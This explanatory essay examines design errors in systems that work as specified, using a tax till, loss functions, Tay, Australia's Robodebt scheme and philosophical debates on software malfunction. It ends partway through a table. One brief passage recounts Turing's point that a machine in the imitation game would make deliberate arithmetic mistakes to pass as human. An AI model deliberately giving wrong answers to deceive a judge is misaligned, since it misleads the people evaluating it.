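# Errors in AI systems that work as designed, and how hidden failures are found

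## What counts as an error in a working system

A system works as designed when it meets its specification, the written or implied statement of what it should do. It can meet its specification and still give wrong results. Its makers may have written the specification badly or, if the system learns from data as most current AI does, trained it towards the wrong target. This is a design error. A malfunction, which is what people usually mean when they say a computer has failed, is a departure from the design, such as a worn-out disk or a stuck sensor. A design error sets off no alarm because nothing has broken, and the people who run the system may not notice it for years.

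A shop till that calculates sales tax is about the simplest case. Suppose the legal rate is 20 per cent, but a clerk setting up the till types 15. The till stores the rate as typed, multiplies correctly and prints the result, so a technician who takes it apart will find nothing to repair. But the receipt for a £200 sale shows tax of £30 instead of the £40 the law requires, and every other receipt for taxed goods will be wrong in the same proportion.

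### Three standards of correctness

Whether the £30 is an error depends on what you compare it with. Suppose the till is specified to multiply the price by the rate in the settings and round to the nearest penny. Fifteen per cent of £200 is £30, so the output meets the specification. But it doesn't serve the till's purpose, because the shop bought the till to collect the tax it owes and will now be £10 short on the sale. The output is also factually wrong, since "tax due: £30" misstates what the law requires.

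Judging the till by its purpose and judging it by the facts give the same result here, but they can give different results. An owner might deliberately type 15 to see how her receipts would look under a proposed rate of 15 per cent. The till then serves her purpose, although the figure it prints is false under current law. A figure can also be accurate to the penny but useless because it reaches the accountant after the filing deadline.

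Whether the receipt meets the specification depends heavily on the wording. If the specification required the till to apply "the legal rate", the same receipt would breach it. If the specification gave the rate as 15 per cent by mistake, the receipt would comply, and the error would be in the specification. If the clerk correctly typed 20 and parliament then raised the rate to 22, the till's receipts would become wrong on the day the new rate took effect, even though nothing inside the till had changed. Identical machines can therefore produce a right output and a wrong one, and examining the machine alone can't show which is which.

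### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the study of how far people can justifiably rely on a system, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. The paper classes a wrongly set parameter as a configuration fault. In the till example, the clerk's wrong setting is the fault, the 15 in memory is the error and the receipt for £30 is the failure.

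The chain can stop early. If the shop sells only exempt goods, the program never uses the rate, and the error never becomes a failure. An outside fault can usually do harm only if the system has an internal weakness, called a vulnerability, such as a settings screen that accepts any number.

In the same taxonomy, the 15 in memory is a latent error, meaning it is present but undetected, and the wrong receipt is an unsignaled failure, meaning it comes with no warning. A warning requires a mechanism that checks the service against some reference. A mechanism that only repeated the multiplication with the stored rate would pass every receipt. To catch the mistake, it would need the legal rate from a source other than the settings.

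Other engineers use "fault", "error" and "failure" differently. The systems and software engineering vocabulary ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 (2017) lists three senses of "error": a human action that produces an incorrect result, a difference between an obtained value and the correct one, and an erroneous state of the system. Khlaaf (2023) follows that vocabulary in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* and describes a fault as the manifestation of an error in software. When the system encounters the fault, it can fail, which means it loses the ability to perform a required function or cannot perform within specified limits. A human error can therefore come before the fault in this scheme, whereas in the 2004 taxonomy the fault comes before the error.

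| Event in the example | Avižienis and colleagues | ISO/IEC/IEEE, with Khlaaf's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk types 15 instead of 20 | Fault | Error (human action) |
| The settings hold 15 | Error, latent | Fault; also an error in the sense of an erroneous state |
| The receipt shows £30 | Failure | Failure, if the required function is to charge the legal tax |

Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, relates the terms in a third way. It defines failure as the loss of ability to perform as required, and notes that a failure results in a fault. Under its entry for *fault* (2015), a fault can also come from a deficiency in specification or design. By these definitions, a till that carried the wrong rate from its first day would have a fault but would never have failed, because it was never able to perform as required. Khlaaf remarks that these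 terms have no consistent meaning across standards and domains. A claim that a system "had no faults" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which vocabulary the speaker is using.

In its plain sense, an error is an output or action that is wrong by some standard. This is closest to the ISO/IEC/IEEE sense of a difference between a value and the "true, specified or theoretically correct value", a phrase that also appears in Electropedia's *error* (2024). But the true value of the tax is £40 and the specified value is £30, so under this definition the till's error is either £10 or nothing, depending on which value is used for the comparison.

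### The written specification or the intended function

Engineers therefore have to choose the standard by which they judge failure. SEBoK's *Failure (glossary)*, part of an online guide to systems engineering, lists definitions that use different standards. Those from the ISO family define failure in terms of a required function. The definition from INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, covers any event in which part of an item does not perform as specified.

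A written specification is a practical standard for judging errors because it exists before the dispute starts, two engineers can compare the same output with it and reach the same answer, and a customer and a supplier can put it in a contract. However, if a supplier wrote the specification to match whatever the machine did, nothing the machine did would count as an error.

Avižienis and colleagues judge whether a service has failed by the system's function, meaning what the system is intended to do. They say a service can fail by not complying with its specification, or it can comply and still fail because the specification did not adequately describe the function. In the second case, the failure reveals a fault in the specification, which may be an omission, a misinterpretation, an unwarranted assumption or a typing mistake. They accept that this approach makes failures "subjective and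 disputable", and that people may recognise a failure only afterwards, through its consequences.

Specifications can also be wrong by demanding too much. The same paper cites the Advanced Automation System, a project to replace ageing air traffic control systems in the United States. Its original requirements allowed 3 seconds of complete outage per year, and a new contract in 1994 raised the limit to 5 minutes. One minute of outage in a year would have broken the old limit but not the new one, even though controllers would have lost the same service.

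To find design errors, it is better to judge a system by its function than by its specification, because comparing outputs with a specification cannot reveal mistakes in the specification itself. But this leaves open whose intention determines the function. If a shopkeeper who wants to underpay his tax orders a till set to 15 per cent, the till meets its specification and serves his purpose, but its receipts are still false.

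Khlaaf argues that AI developers have confused safety with a system's meeting its intent, whereas safety engineers also ask what harm may come from the intent itself. Her example is a self-driving car. A system requirement might be that the car move into the appropriate lane for an approaching turn. A separate safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that always reached its lane by cutting in would meet the system requirement every time. A fuller account of what the designers intended could exclude cutting in, but they would have to think of the other road users before they could write it. Khlaaf argues for a separate risk assessment largely because good intentions do not guarantee that they will.

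### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

Alan Turing drew a similar line in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, while answering the claim that machines cannot make mistakes. He thought the claim ran together two kinds of mistake. Errors of functioning come from a mechanical or electrical fault that makes the machine behave otherwise than its designers intended. Philosophers tend to ignore these and to discuss abstract machines, which are mathematical fictions and by definition never break. In that sense one can truly say that machines never make mistakes. (Philosophers still dispute whether a program that follows its design can malfunction at all.)

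Unlike errors of functioning, errors of conclusion arise only when someone attaches a meaning to the machine's output signals. Turing saw no reason to think machines were immune to them. His example is a machine that does nothing but type "0 = 1". The line is neither true nor false until someone interprets it. It is false as arithmetic, but it would be true if the middle sign meant "comes before". Similarly, the digits 30 on the till become a claim about the law only because of the words "tax due" and the practice of shopkeeping. An engineer can use the design to test for errors of functioning, but to find an error of conclusion, someone must know both what the output is supposed to mean and the relevant facts about the world.

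In Turing's imitation game, a judge puts typed questions to a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Turing wrote that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because the judge might try to identify it by its accuracy. Each wrong sum is an error of conclusion by the standard of arithmetic, even though it is what the machine should produce by the standard of the game.

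Turing's distinction has a gap because many outputs make no claim. A command to a car's brakes is neither true nor false, so if it arrives as designed and the car hits a wall, the failure fits neither of his kinds of error well. The standard for such outputs is whether they serve their purpose.

A well-designed system can still reach a false conclusion. Turing mentions a machine that reasons by scientific induction, drawing general conclusions from particular cases, and says we must expect this method to give wrong results occasionally. He also notes that most English children decide, from the evidence around them, that everybody speaks English.

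### Loss, or error as a quantity

Machine learning systems generalise from examples, and their builders use "error" in a narrower sense, to mean the difference between a model's output and the desired one. A loss function is a formula that measures this difference. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to reduce the loss.

*Loss* (Campolo, 2025) traces how this sense grew out of an older one. For astronomers, whose repeated measurements of the same quantity disagreed, error was the distance between a known measurement and an unknown true value. Around 1800 Legendre proposed choosing the estimate that minimizes the sum of the squared errors. The word "loss" entered statistics in 1939, when Abraham Wald used it for the cost of an error, which could often be stated in money in industrial production. John von Neumann, lecturing from the late 1940s, used "error"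 to mean the random malfunction of components, which corresponds to Turing's errors of functioning, and looked for ways to build networks that would stay accurate enough when some of their parts misfired.

Frank Rosenblatt, who introduced the perceptron, an early learning network, in 1958, redefined error in a later report as the difference between the response obtained and the response desired. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed how to use such differences to train networks with intermediate layers. Their method compares the final output with the desired one, then passes the error backwards through the network, changing the weights at each layer. Vladimir Vapnik later characterised kinds of learning task by their loss functions. Sorting items into classes uses 0–1 loss, which counts each wrong answer as one, and predicting a quantity uses squared loss. In his scheme a "supervisor"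 provides the responses that the learner must match.

The important change in Campolo's history is in what people take as known. Astronomers used errors to estimate a true value they didn't have, whereas machine learning engineers start with the desired outputs. Campolo describes Rosenblatt's step as a subtle shift from uncertainty to normativity, meaning from asking what is the case to deciding what the machine ought to produce. The loss is a sound measure of error only if that decision is right, and the formula doesn't check whether it is.

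The till can be rebuilt as a learning system to show this. Let the model multiply the price by a single weight, *w*, and let it learn from two past receipts, for sales of £100 and £200. The clerk who labelled them believed that the rate was 15 per cent, so the desired outputs are £15 and £30. Suppose that *w* happens to start at 0.20, the legal rate. The loss is the average squared difference from the labels:

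Before training, *w* = 0.20: outputs 20 and 40, loss = [(20 − 15)² + (40 − 30)²] / 2 = 62.5

After training, *w* = 0.15: outputs 15 and 30, loss = [(15 − 15)² + (30 − 30)²] / 2 = 0

The usual method, gradient descent, changes the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope of the loss at 0.20 is 2,500, so a step size of 0.00002 lowers the weight from 0.20 to 0.15 in a single update. Training has worked perfectly, but the calculator is now wrong, because the same average squared difference, measured against the law, has risen from 0 to 62.5.

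Engineers normally test a trained model on examples it has not seen, but if the same clerk labelled those too, the test loss will also be zero. The labels in this example are mistaken. Labels can also accurately record the wrong quantity, as when a model's builder uses health spending as a proxy for health need.

At least in the basic stage of training, a language model's desired output is the next word of some existing text. Campolo's *Why We Should Take Errors Seriously in the Age of AI* points out that every text ChatGPT produces results from a process of gradually correcting errors in predicting sequences of words. Training measures those errors against the existing text, so if the text contains a false date, shifting probability from the true date to the false one lowers the model's loss on that passage.

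## The argument that a working system hides its own errors

The till in the tax example could print false receipts for years because every receipt matched the till's settings. Several philosophers and sociologists have made broader claims that the smooth working of a system keeps people from seeing its mistakes. The argument has no standard version, so the six steps below reconstruct it from their separate claims. None of these writers has defended all six.

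1. People notice an error when they compare an output with some standard and find that the two do not match.
2. People who run a working system normally compare its outputs with the standard that its design supplies, such as a specification, a table of settings or a set of labelled examples.
3. If that standard contains a mistake, a system that follows it faithfully will produce outputs that match it.
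4. Normal checking will therefore turn up no mismatch.
5. Without a mismatch, people have no occasion to examine how the makers put the system together, so the place where they went wrong drops out of view.
6. A system's design errors are therefore hardest to notice when it is working well.

Steps 3 and 4 are hard to dispute, since you can't find a mistake in a ruler by measuring it against itself. Steps 2 and 5 describe how people behave, and they can be false for a particular system. For example, an accountant who checks the till's receipts against the rate on the tax office's website, a standard that did not come from the till, will find the mistake in minutes.

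The weak version of the argument is that nobody can recognise a design error by the system's own standard. A stronger version is that nobody can recognise the error at all while the system keeps working. This follows only if the people concerned have no other standard to use, perhaps because the system has come to supply everything they might compare its outputs with.

An output is an error only if it is wrong by some standard, so the strong version of the argument, in which no standard could reveal the error, contradicts itself. Nobody can give an example of such an error either, because they would have to recognise it first.

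A defender of the strong version can reply that a standard may exist even if nobody can apply it. Suppose a casual worker earned nothing in one fortnight of March 2011, but her employer has since closed and her payslips are gone. Nobody can now prove what she earned, yet a statement that she earned A$500 is still false. People can also know that such errors exist without being able to identify one. If many casual workers have idle fortnights, and all of them are said to have earned steadily, some of those claims must be false. This reply supports the strong version for particular people at a particular time, but not as a claim about design errors in general.

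### Tools that people notice when they break

The idea that things become invisible when they work smoothly has its best-known philosophical source in section 16 of Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927). People using tools attend to the work and hardly notice the tools. A damaged tool or unsuitable material becomes conspicuous, and people discover the problem through use rather than by studying the thing's properties. A missing tool makes the remaining ones obtrusive, as the translators explain in a note, and a thing that stands in the way of the work is obstinate. Each interruption makes people aware of what the tool was for, and through that, of the whole workshop to which it belonged.

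Heidegger was analysing what it is for people to live in a world, and he made no claim about undetected mistakes. His account also differs from the reconstructed argument in what an interruption reveals. In his account, users notice the workshop they had in view all along without attending to it, whereas a wrong tax rate may be something nobody in the shop ever knew about.

Heidegger's examples also include unsuitable material, which need not be damaged. People can therefore notice a badly designed tool because it is no use for the job. The shopkeeper doesn't notice the till because the drawer still opens, customers pay and the queue moves despite its mistake. If Heidegger is right about how people notice tools, design errors will stay hidden longest when they harm people other than the system's users.

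Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores applied Heidegger's analysis to computers in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986). Someone writing on a word processor thinks about the words and notices the keyboard only when something goes wrong, such as a letter failing to appear on the screen. Winograd and Flores call such an interruption a breakdown and advise designers to anticipate breakdowns and give users ways to handle them. This is good advice for failures that interrupt someone, but a word processor that silently saved the wrong version of a file would cause no breakdown until the writer opened the file again.

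In *Pandora's Hope* (1999) the sociologist Bruno Latour uses the term "blackboxing" for the way in which technical work becomes invisible through its own success. While a machine runs well, people need to think only about what goes in and what comes out. His example is an overhead projector that breaks down. As the repairers gather round it, everyone remembers that it consists of many parts, each with a function of its own. (The engineer Henry Petroski made a related point about designers who trust what has not yet failed.)

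Latour's account supports step 5 better than step 4. A black box hides its inner workings, but people can still compare its outputs with anything they choose. Someone who checked a receipt from the till against the legal rate would know at once that it was wrong, but would still have to find out whether the arithmetic, the settings or the clerk's instructions caused the error.

### Where mistakes enter a learning system

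The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli has tried to list the places where machine learning goes wrong. Pasquinelli (2019), in *How a Machine Learns and Fails*, complains that developers have many techniques for correcting errors but rarely discuss what kinds of error there are. He divides a system into its training data, its learning algorithm and the application of the finished model, and distinguishes three kinds of bias:

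- World bias consists of inequalities that exist in society before anyone collects data about it.
- Data bias enters when people capture, format and label the data, often with old or crude categories.
- Algorithmic bias is the further distortion that comes from compressing the data and approximating the patterns in them.

Pasquinelli adds limits, such as the failure to recognise something that appears only once, and vulnerabilities that an attacker can exploit. He puts fallacies in a separate class because people commit them. If a model correctly records that two things go together and an official then treats one as the cause of the other, he attributes the mistake to the person, not the machine.

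His account of training bears on step 2. Engineers stop training when somebody decides that the error rate on a set of test examples is acceptable, and Pasquinelli holds that no scientific method settles when that is. This goes too far, because statisticians have methods for estimating how a model will perform on further examples of the same kind, though those methods can't establish whether the examples were the right ones. One of his cases is LeNet, an early network for reading handwritten digits. The standard collection of digits for such systems came only from American high school students and Census Bureau employees. If the test digits come from the same two groups, a low error rate shows that the network can read their handwriting, but it is little evidence that the network can read the handwriting of people elsewhere who put a bar through their sevens.

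People can also find and repair a system's errors without examining whether anyone should use it. TU Delft's *The political dimension of algorithmic error* (2023) draws on the historian Théo Lepage-Richer, who found that machine learning researchers treat an error less as a limit on what an algorithm can know than as information for training a better one. The article gives the example of an art project by Liam Young and Jacob Jonas, in which dancers move unpredictably to confuse software that recognises people by their gait. Their movements would make excellent training data for that software. A critic who objects to such software only because it makes mistakes has, in effect, given its developers a list of repairs without addressing whether it should be used. The criticism is still worth making, because a person whom the police have detained over a false match has good reason to want fewer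 such errors.

### Tay, and the difference between a bug and a policy

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, and soon withdrew it because it was posting racist and sexist messages. Louise Amoore devotes a chapter of *Cloud Ethics* (2020) to "the madness of algorithms". According to Jeffery's (2021) review of the book, she sees Tay's behaviour as a result of the algorithm's rational design, rather than the aberration that popular accounts described. Such algorithms constantly alter their parameters to generate new outputs, and the offensive ones come from the same process as the rest.

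Amoore, a political geographer, makes the same claim about bias. Guha, in another review, *Louise Amoore, ‘Cloud Ethics’*, quotes her as holding that algorithms "categorically require bias and assumption to function in the world". On this view, an engineer cannot simply delete the biased step, because a neural network's behaviour lies in the relations among its functions and not in a list of steps. Guha supports this with an example from the scholar Safiya Noble. Google altered its search results for "black girls" after Noble and others had shown that they were sexist, but according to Guha, similar searches for Asian girls or Latinas still brought up sexually explicit results. The company had treated one search as a glitch and left the underlying cause in place. The example shows that a narrow repair can miss the cause, but not that a broader repair would have been impossible.

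Even if every bad output is normal functioning, a bug still differs from a policy, because "normal functioning" describes how an output came about and not whether anyone wanted it. A policy is a kind of output that the people responsible know about and choose to keep. Tay's messages came from the mechanism Microsoft had built, but they were errors when judged by the purpose Microsoft built it for. Without this distinction, a company could excuse any harmful result as something that learning systems do, and a critic could treat any slip as a deliberate choice.

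A practical test is to show the output to the people in charge and see whether they correct it or defend it. By this test, a bug can become a policy when somebody reports it and they decide to leave it alone. The test is imperfect because people can pretend not to have known. *Oops?* (Ananny and Hudson, 2025), the introduction to a collection of essays on error, describes one by Eugene Jang about healthcare companies that knowingly use faulty decision software for financial gain. The software's makers may not have intended its errors, but a company that keeps using it for financial gain has adopted those errors as policy.

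### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments. Its debts date from July 2015 to November 2019, according to Services Australia's *Information about income apportionment*. Anyone could do its central calculation by hand, and the scheme did not learn from data. This makes it a useful test of the argument, because complexity can't explain why people missed its errors.

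The Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) describes how the scheme calculated debts. The Department of Human Services (DHS) took tax office records of the income employers had reported for a person over a financial year. An automated system compared this with the income the person had declared to DHS. If the two differed, DHS told the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, could not explain it or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer had named, often the whole year. If the averaged income was high enough to reduce the benefit for any fortnight, the system recorded an overpayment, and DHS demanded the money back.

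Under the Social Security Act 1991, entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Averaging a full year's income gives the right figure for each fortnight only if the person earned the same amount every time.

This example uses round figures and a simplified benefit rule. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar the recipient earns above A$100 in that fortnight. A casual worker earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. In the other 13 she has no work, truthfully declares that she has earned nothing and receives the full benefit, A$6,500 in all. The tax office records her earnings for the year as A$26,000.

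| For each fortnight without work | By actual income | By averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

The alleged debt comes to A$5,850 over 13 fortnights, though by law she owes nothing. The scheme could also add a 10 per cent penalty, raising the demand to A$6,435, only A$65 less than she had received.

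The calculation passes every internal check. The 26 averaged amounts add up to A$26,000, and the subtraction is correct. Suppose a second person earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claimed the benefit for 13 of them and declared no income. The tax office would have the same A$26,000 for him, and the system would calculate the same A$5,850, but this debt would be real. The annual figure does not distinguish the honest claimant from the dishonest one, though their payslips would. The weak version of the argument is therefore true of Robodebt, since the system's own data and rules could not have shown that the woman's debt was false.

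Irregular earnings were not unusual among the people affected. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that people without standard full-time hours were unlikely to have steady earnings through the year. Students were especially unlikely to, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

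DHS planned to apply the process to 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which were possible overpayments but not yet debts. Previously, its officers had used such discrepancies only to choose about 20,000 files a year for manual review, and had asked employers for details before deciding whether anyone owed money. By 27 January 2017, on the department's figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. For the whole scheme, ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’* gives a total of A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. A government statement, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

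### Who recognised the error, and when

The strong version of the argument fails because people recognised the error before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, and a policy adviser warned that debts calculated this way might be wrong. The 2015 proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

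Recipients recognised the problem too. From September 2016 DHS was sending 20,000 notifications a week, and by December newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of the debts from debt collectors. That month the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the minister and identified averaging as a source of the inaccuracies.

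People could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members then set a number of the debts aside because averaging alone could not prove what anyone had earned. DHS obtained other evidence and corrected those cases as the tribunal had directed, but kept averaging everyone else's income. It disagreed with the decisions but did not refer them to DSS to consider an appeal. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz also told DSS in draft advice that the method was not permissible. DSS did not have the advice completed and did not act on it.

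Two cases in the Federal Court ended the practice. In *Masterton*, government lawyers advised in March 2019 that averaging could not establish the debt, and DHS recalculated it as nil, hoping to end the case without a ruling. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged income could not support a debt without further evidence that the person's earnings were steady. The government settled *Amato* in November, and the court declared that averaged tax office data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

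All these people used a standard from outside the scheme, either the Act or a record of what someone had actually earned. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, relied much more on the scheme's own standard. He examined its "business rules" and reported in April 2017 that they captured what the law required, and that the debts the system raised were accurate given the information available to it. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

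This case only partly illustrates step 2, because people concealed the error, though the accurate arithmetic may have made that easier. The Ombudsman had also seen the advice from 2014, along with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, had intentionally misled him.

Robodebt also departs from the argument because it did not work smoothly. The online system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, counted earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name, and went down. DHS paused it in January 2017 to deal with such problems and restarted it after the Ombudsman's report. People complained about these malfunctions, but DHS could have repaired every one and still charged the casual worker A$5,850. A system that partly works can therefore hide a design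 error as well as one that works perfectly, because people concentrate on fixing its malfunctions.

Averaging was a policy rather than an error, if the test is whether the people in charge defend an output or correct it. Officials had the legal advice before the scheme began, and when public complaints arrived in early 2017, the government attacked the complainants in the media and maintained that nothing had changed. Some of the officers who ran the system may have sincerely believed in it, and the false debts would have been errors they had not noticed, but those who knew of the advice could have foreseen them.

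### The power to have an error recognised

For most of the time the scheme ran, the people who recognised the error could not stop it. A recipient who had kept her payslips could show that her debt was false, and a tribunal member could cancel it, but neither could change the method for the next person. Ananny and Hudson argue that whether a system "works" or "fails" depends on whose thresholds matter, and on who has the power to diagnose a problem, repair it and assign responsibility.

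Taken too far, this argument would mean that something is an error only if powerful people agree to call it one. The casual worker's debt was as false in 2016, when DHS insisted on it, as it was in 2019, when the government conceded. Her earnings were a matter of fact, and the Act already made them decisive. Power determined how long the department could keep acting as if the debt were real. Ananny and Hudson's argument is most persuasive as a claim about who gets to act on an error. In Robodebt, that claim explains the five years between the first legal advice and the court's declaration better than the idea that the error was hidden.

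Some recipients could not prove the error even in their own cases. DHS asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep their payslips for only six months, and some employers had since gone out of business. The Royal Commission concluded that some people undoubtedly paid money they did not owe because they were practically or psychologically unable to prove that they did not owe it. For them, the strong version of the argument was close to the truth until the government accepted that it had to prove the debts.

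In 2020 the government announced that it would refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and write off A$1.751 billion in debts. That November it settled a class action on the day the trial was due to start. The New Daily (2023) put the settlement at A$1.2 billion. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval, to settle a later action that relied on evidence from the Royal Commission. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that the commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

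The Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The latter found serious corrupt conduct by two of them, Wilson and Mark Withnell, a DHS manager who had intentionally misled DSS officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, and it did not refer Wilson's or Withnell's case to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence. Amoore doubts that anyone can trace the harm done by a machine learning system to a single author. Robodebt doesn't refute her, since people wrote its rules by hand, but it shows that an investigator can sometimes identify who kept a known error in place even when many people helped build the system.

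Besides Robodebt, the welfare agency used another calculation that spread income over the wrong fortnights. Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* (2025) describes this method, called income apportionment. Officials used it when they did not know exactly when a person had earned the money, or when a period of work did not line up with a benefit fortnight. They divided the earnings across two or more benefit fortnights in situations where the law did not permit it.

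## Whether software that does what it was built to do can malfunction

Most people would have said that the Robodebt software malfunctioned when it deleted income that people had declared. Some philosophers would say instead that, unless the hardware was at fault, the program was following its instructions and whoever wrote them made the mistake. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero reach this conclusion in *On malfunctioning software* (2015) by comparing programs with cameras, ovens and other manufactured things.

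### Dysfunction and misfunction

"On Malfunctioning Software" divides malfunction into two kinds. A thing dysfunctions when it is less reliable or less effective at its job than people can justifiably expect of its type. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth usually starts the engine but fails whenever the gap lines up with the flywheel, so it is unreliable. An old, cracked windscreen wiper leaves streaks, so it is ineffective. A thing misfunctions when it does its job but also has a harmful side effect that it need not have. One example is a film camera that takes good pictures but can get hot enough to burn the person holding it.

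Whether an object (a token) dysfunctions depends on how it compares with others of its kind (its type). If every pen of some model writes badly, the fault is in the design, and no single pen dysfunctions, because each writes as well as that design allows.

A whole product type can misfunction. One model of gas oven cooked food properly and none of its parts had failed, but it tended to scorch the kitchen floor because it had no adequate heat shield underneath. The scorching counts as a misfunction because other ovens avoid it. Petrol cars' exhaust is also harmful, but Floridi and colleagues do not call this a misfunction as long as drivers cannot get a comparable alternative without extraordinary effort. They expect this judgement to change as cleaner vehicles spread. A car could therefore begin to misfunction without itself changing, much as the till's receipts became wrong when parliament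 changed the tax rate.

Floridi and colleagues treat safety as a constraint on how a camera performs its function, not as part of the function itself. If the function were "to take pictures without burning anyone", overheating would be a dysfunction, but they argue that nobody could finish listing the harms a camera must not cause. Khlaaf similarly separated a self-driving car's safety requirements from its system requirements.

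### Why a copy of a program cannot dysfunction

In software, the type is roughly the compiled program and a token is one copy that a computer can run. Suppose a programmer means to multiply *x* by *y* but writes code that adds them. Given 3 and 4, every copy returns 7 instead of 12. Floridi and colleagues, who give this example, argue that a copy should be judged by the function its code actually determines, which is addition, so 7 is correct. No copy does better than any other, so none dysfunctions. If an overheated chip changes the result, the hardware has failed. If the compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, makes a mistake, the error is in the compiler, and the same argument applies to it.

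Floridi and colleagues also deny that a single copy of a program can misfunction. In December 2007, the makers of EVE Online, a multiplayer game, released a graphics upgrade that deleted boot.ini, a file Windows uses to start up. In the company's own account, *About the boot.ini issue*, Thorsteinsson (2007) admits that some computers then failed to start. Floridi and colleagues, who date the bug to 2008, trace it to the game's use of a file with the same name. Every copy contained the same mistake, so there was no normal copy to compare with a faulty one.

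A type of software can misfunction, but only by comparison with another type. For example, a version of Microsoft Word might restart whenever a user typed in English, switched to a right-to-left language and then indented the text. If OpenOffice Writer, a comparable program, handled the same steps without restarting, Word would misfunction as a type. If no other word processor existed, the comparison would be with a possible program that met the same requirements without restarting. Floridi and colleagues call this a loose sense of misfunction, because the cause is always a mistake in the design or the specification. They conclude that software cannot malfunction in the strict sense.

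This conclusion depends largely on the choice of standard. If the code defines what the program should do, the program can never be wrong. Floridi and colleagues accept that someone made an error when the program added instead of multiplying, but they attribute it to the designer. They therefore disagree with ordinary speech mainly about where the error lies and who is responsible for it.

People can copy software more exactly than hardware. Two wipers from the same factory wear at different rates, while two copies of a program normally contain the same instructions. But if a scratch on a CD alters one instruction, that copy becomes less reliable than the others, which is how Floridi and colleagues define dysfunction. They avoid concluding that the software dysfunctions only by attributing the damage to the hardware, and they concede that such cases are debatable.

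### The reply from programming practice

de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, argue that this reasoning rests on two assumptions. One is complete control, the idea that an engineer determines everything a machine does by writing its software. The other is self-containedness, the idea that the software is a single unit that fixes the machine's behaviour without help from anything else.

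They reject both because of how people now make and run software. Programs have become too complex for any technique to reliably locate every fault, so engineers do not have complete control. Many agents also help create and run a program, so its performance can vary, often for the worse, without a hardware failure or a design error. They also worry about blame, because if every failure that isn't the hardware's is a design error, software engineers have wider responsibilities than the makers of other things. De Haas (2025), in *Can’t software malfunction?*, a short summary of the article, adds that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it.

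The EVE Online upgrade is a good test case. According to Thorsteinsson, only some of the affected computers failed to recover, so you could not predict the upgrade's effect on a computer from the game's code alone. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025) report in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* that de Haas and Houkes partly blame the engineers of Windows, which did not refuse the request to delete the file. Buda and colleagues object that this only shifts responsibility from one group of software engineers to another.

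The argument about complexity is the weaker part of the reply. A design error that no technique can reliably find is still a design error, though its obscurity may be a reason to blame the designer less. The argument against self-containedness is stronger, because two programs can each meet their own specification and still clash when they share a computer. Floridi and colleagues could say that the game and Windows together form a larger system with a bad design, but nobody designed that system or wrote a specification for it, so their theory has no designer to attribute the error to. This refutes the claim that hardware failures and mistakes in some program's design account for every case, though it doesn't prove that software can malfunction in their sense.

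### One bug at each level

Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, had earlier argued that "malfunction", as philosophers of technology use the word, covers only one type of computing error. Their taxonomy sorts errors by the level at which they enter, from the statement of what a system should do down to the circuits. Manganini (2025), in *Bias and Miscomputation*, a doctoral thesis, explains that each level carries out the one above it, which also supplies the standard for judging it. The taxonomy has four types of error:

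- A mistake is a misunderstanding between the people responsible for different levels.
- A failure is a requirement that someone has formulated wrongly or carried out poorly.
- A slip is an error of syntax or meaning in the code.
- An operational malfunction is a hardware fault while the program runs.

Manganini describes traffic lights at the crossing of two roads, North and East. The designer wants vehicles to cross safely, and the specification requires that at least one light always show red. The table adds invented bugs to her example, along with the designer's intention as a level above the specification.

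| Level | Content | Bug | Type |
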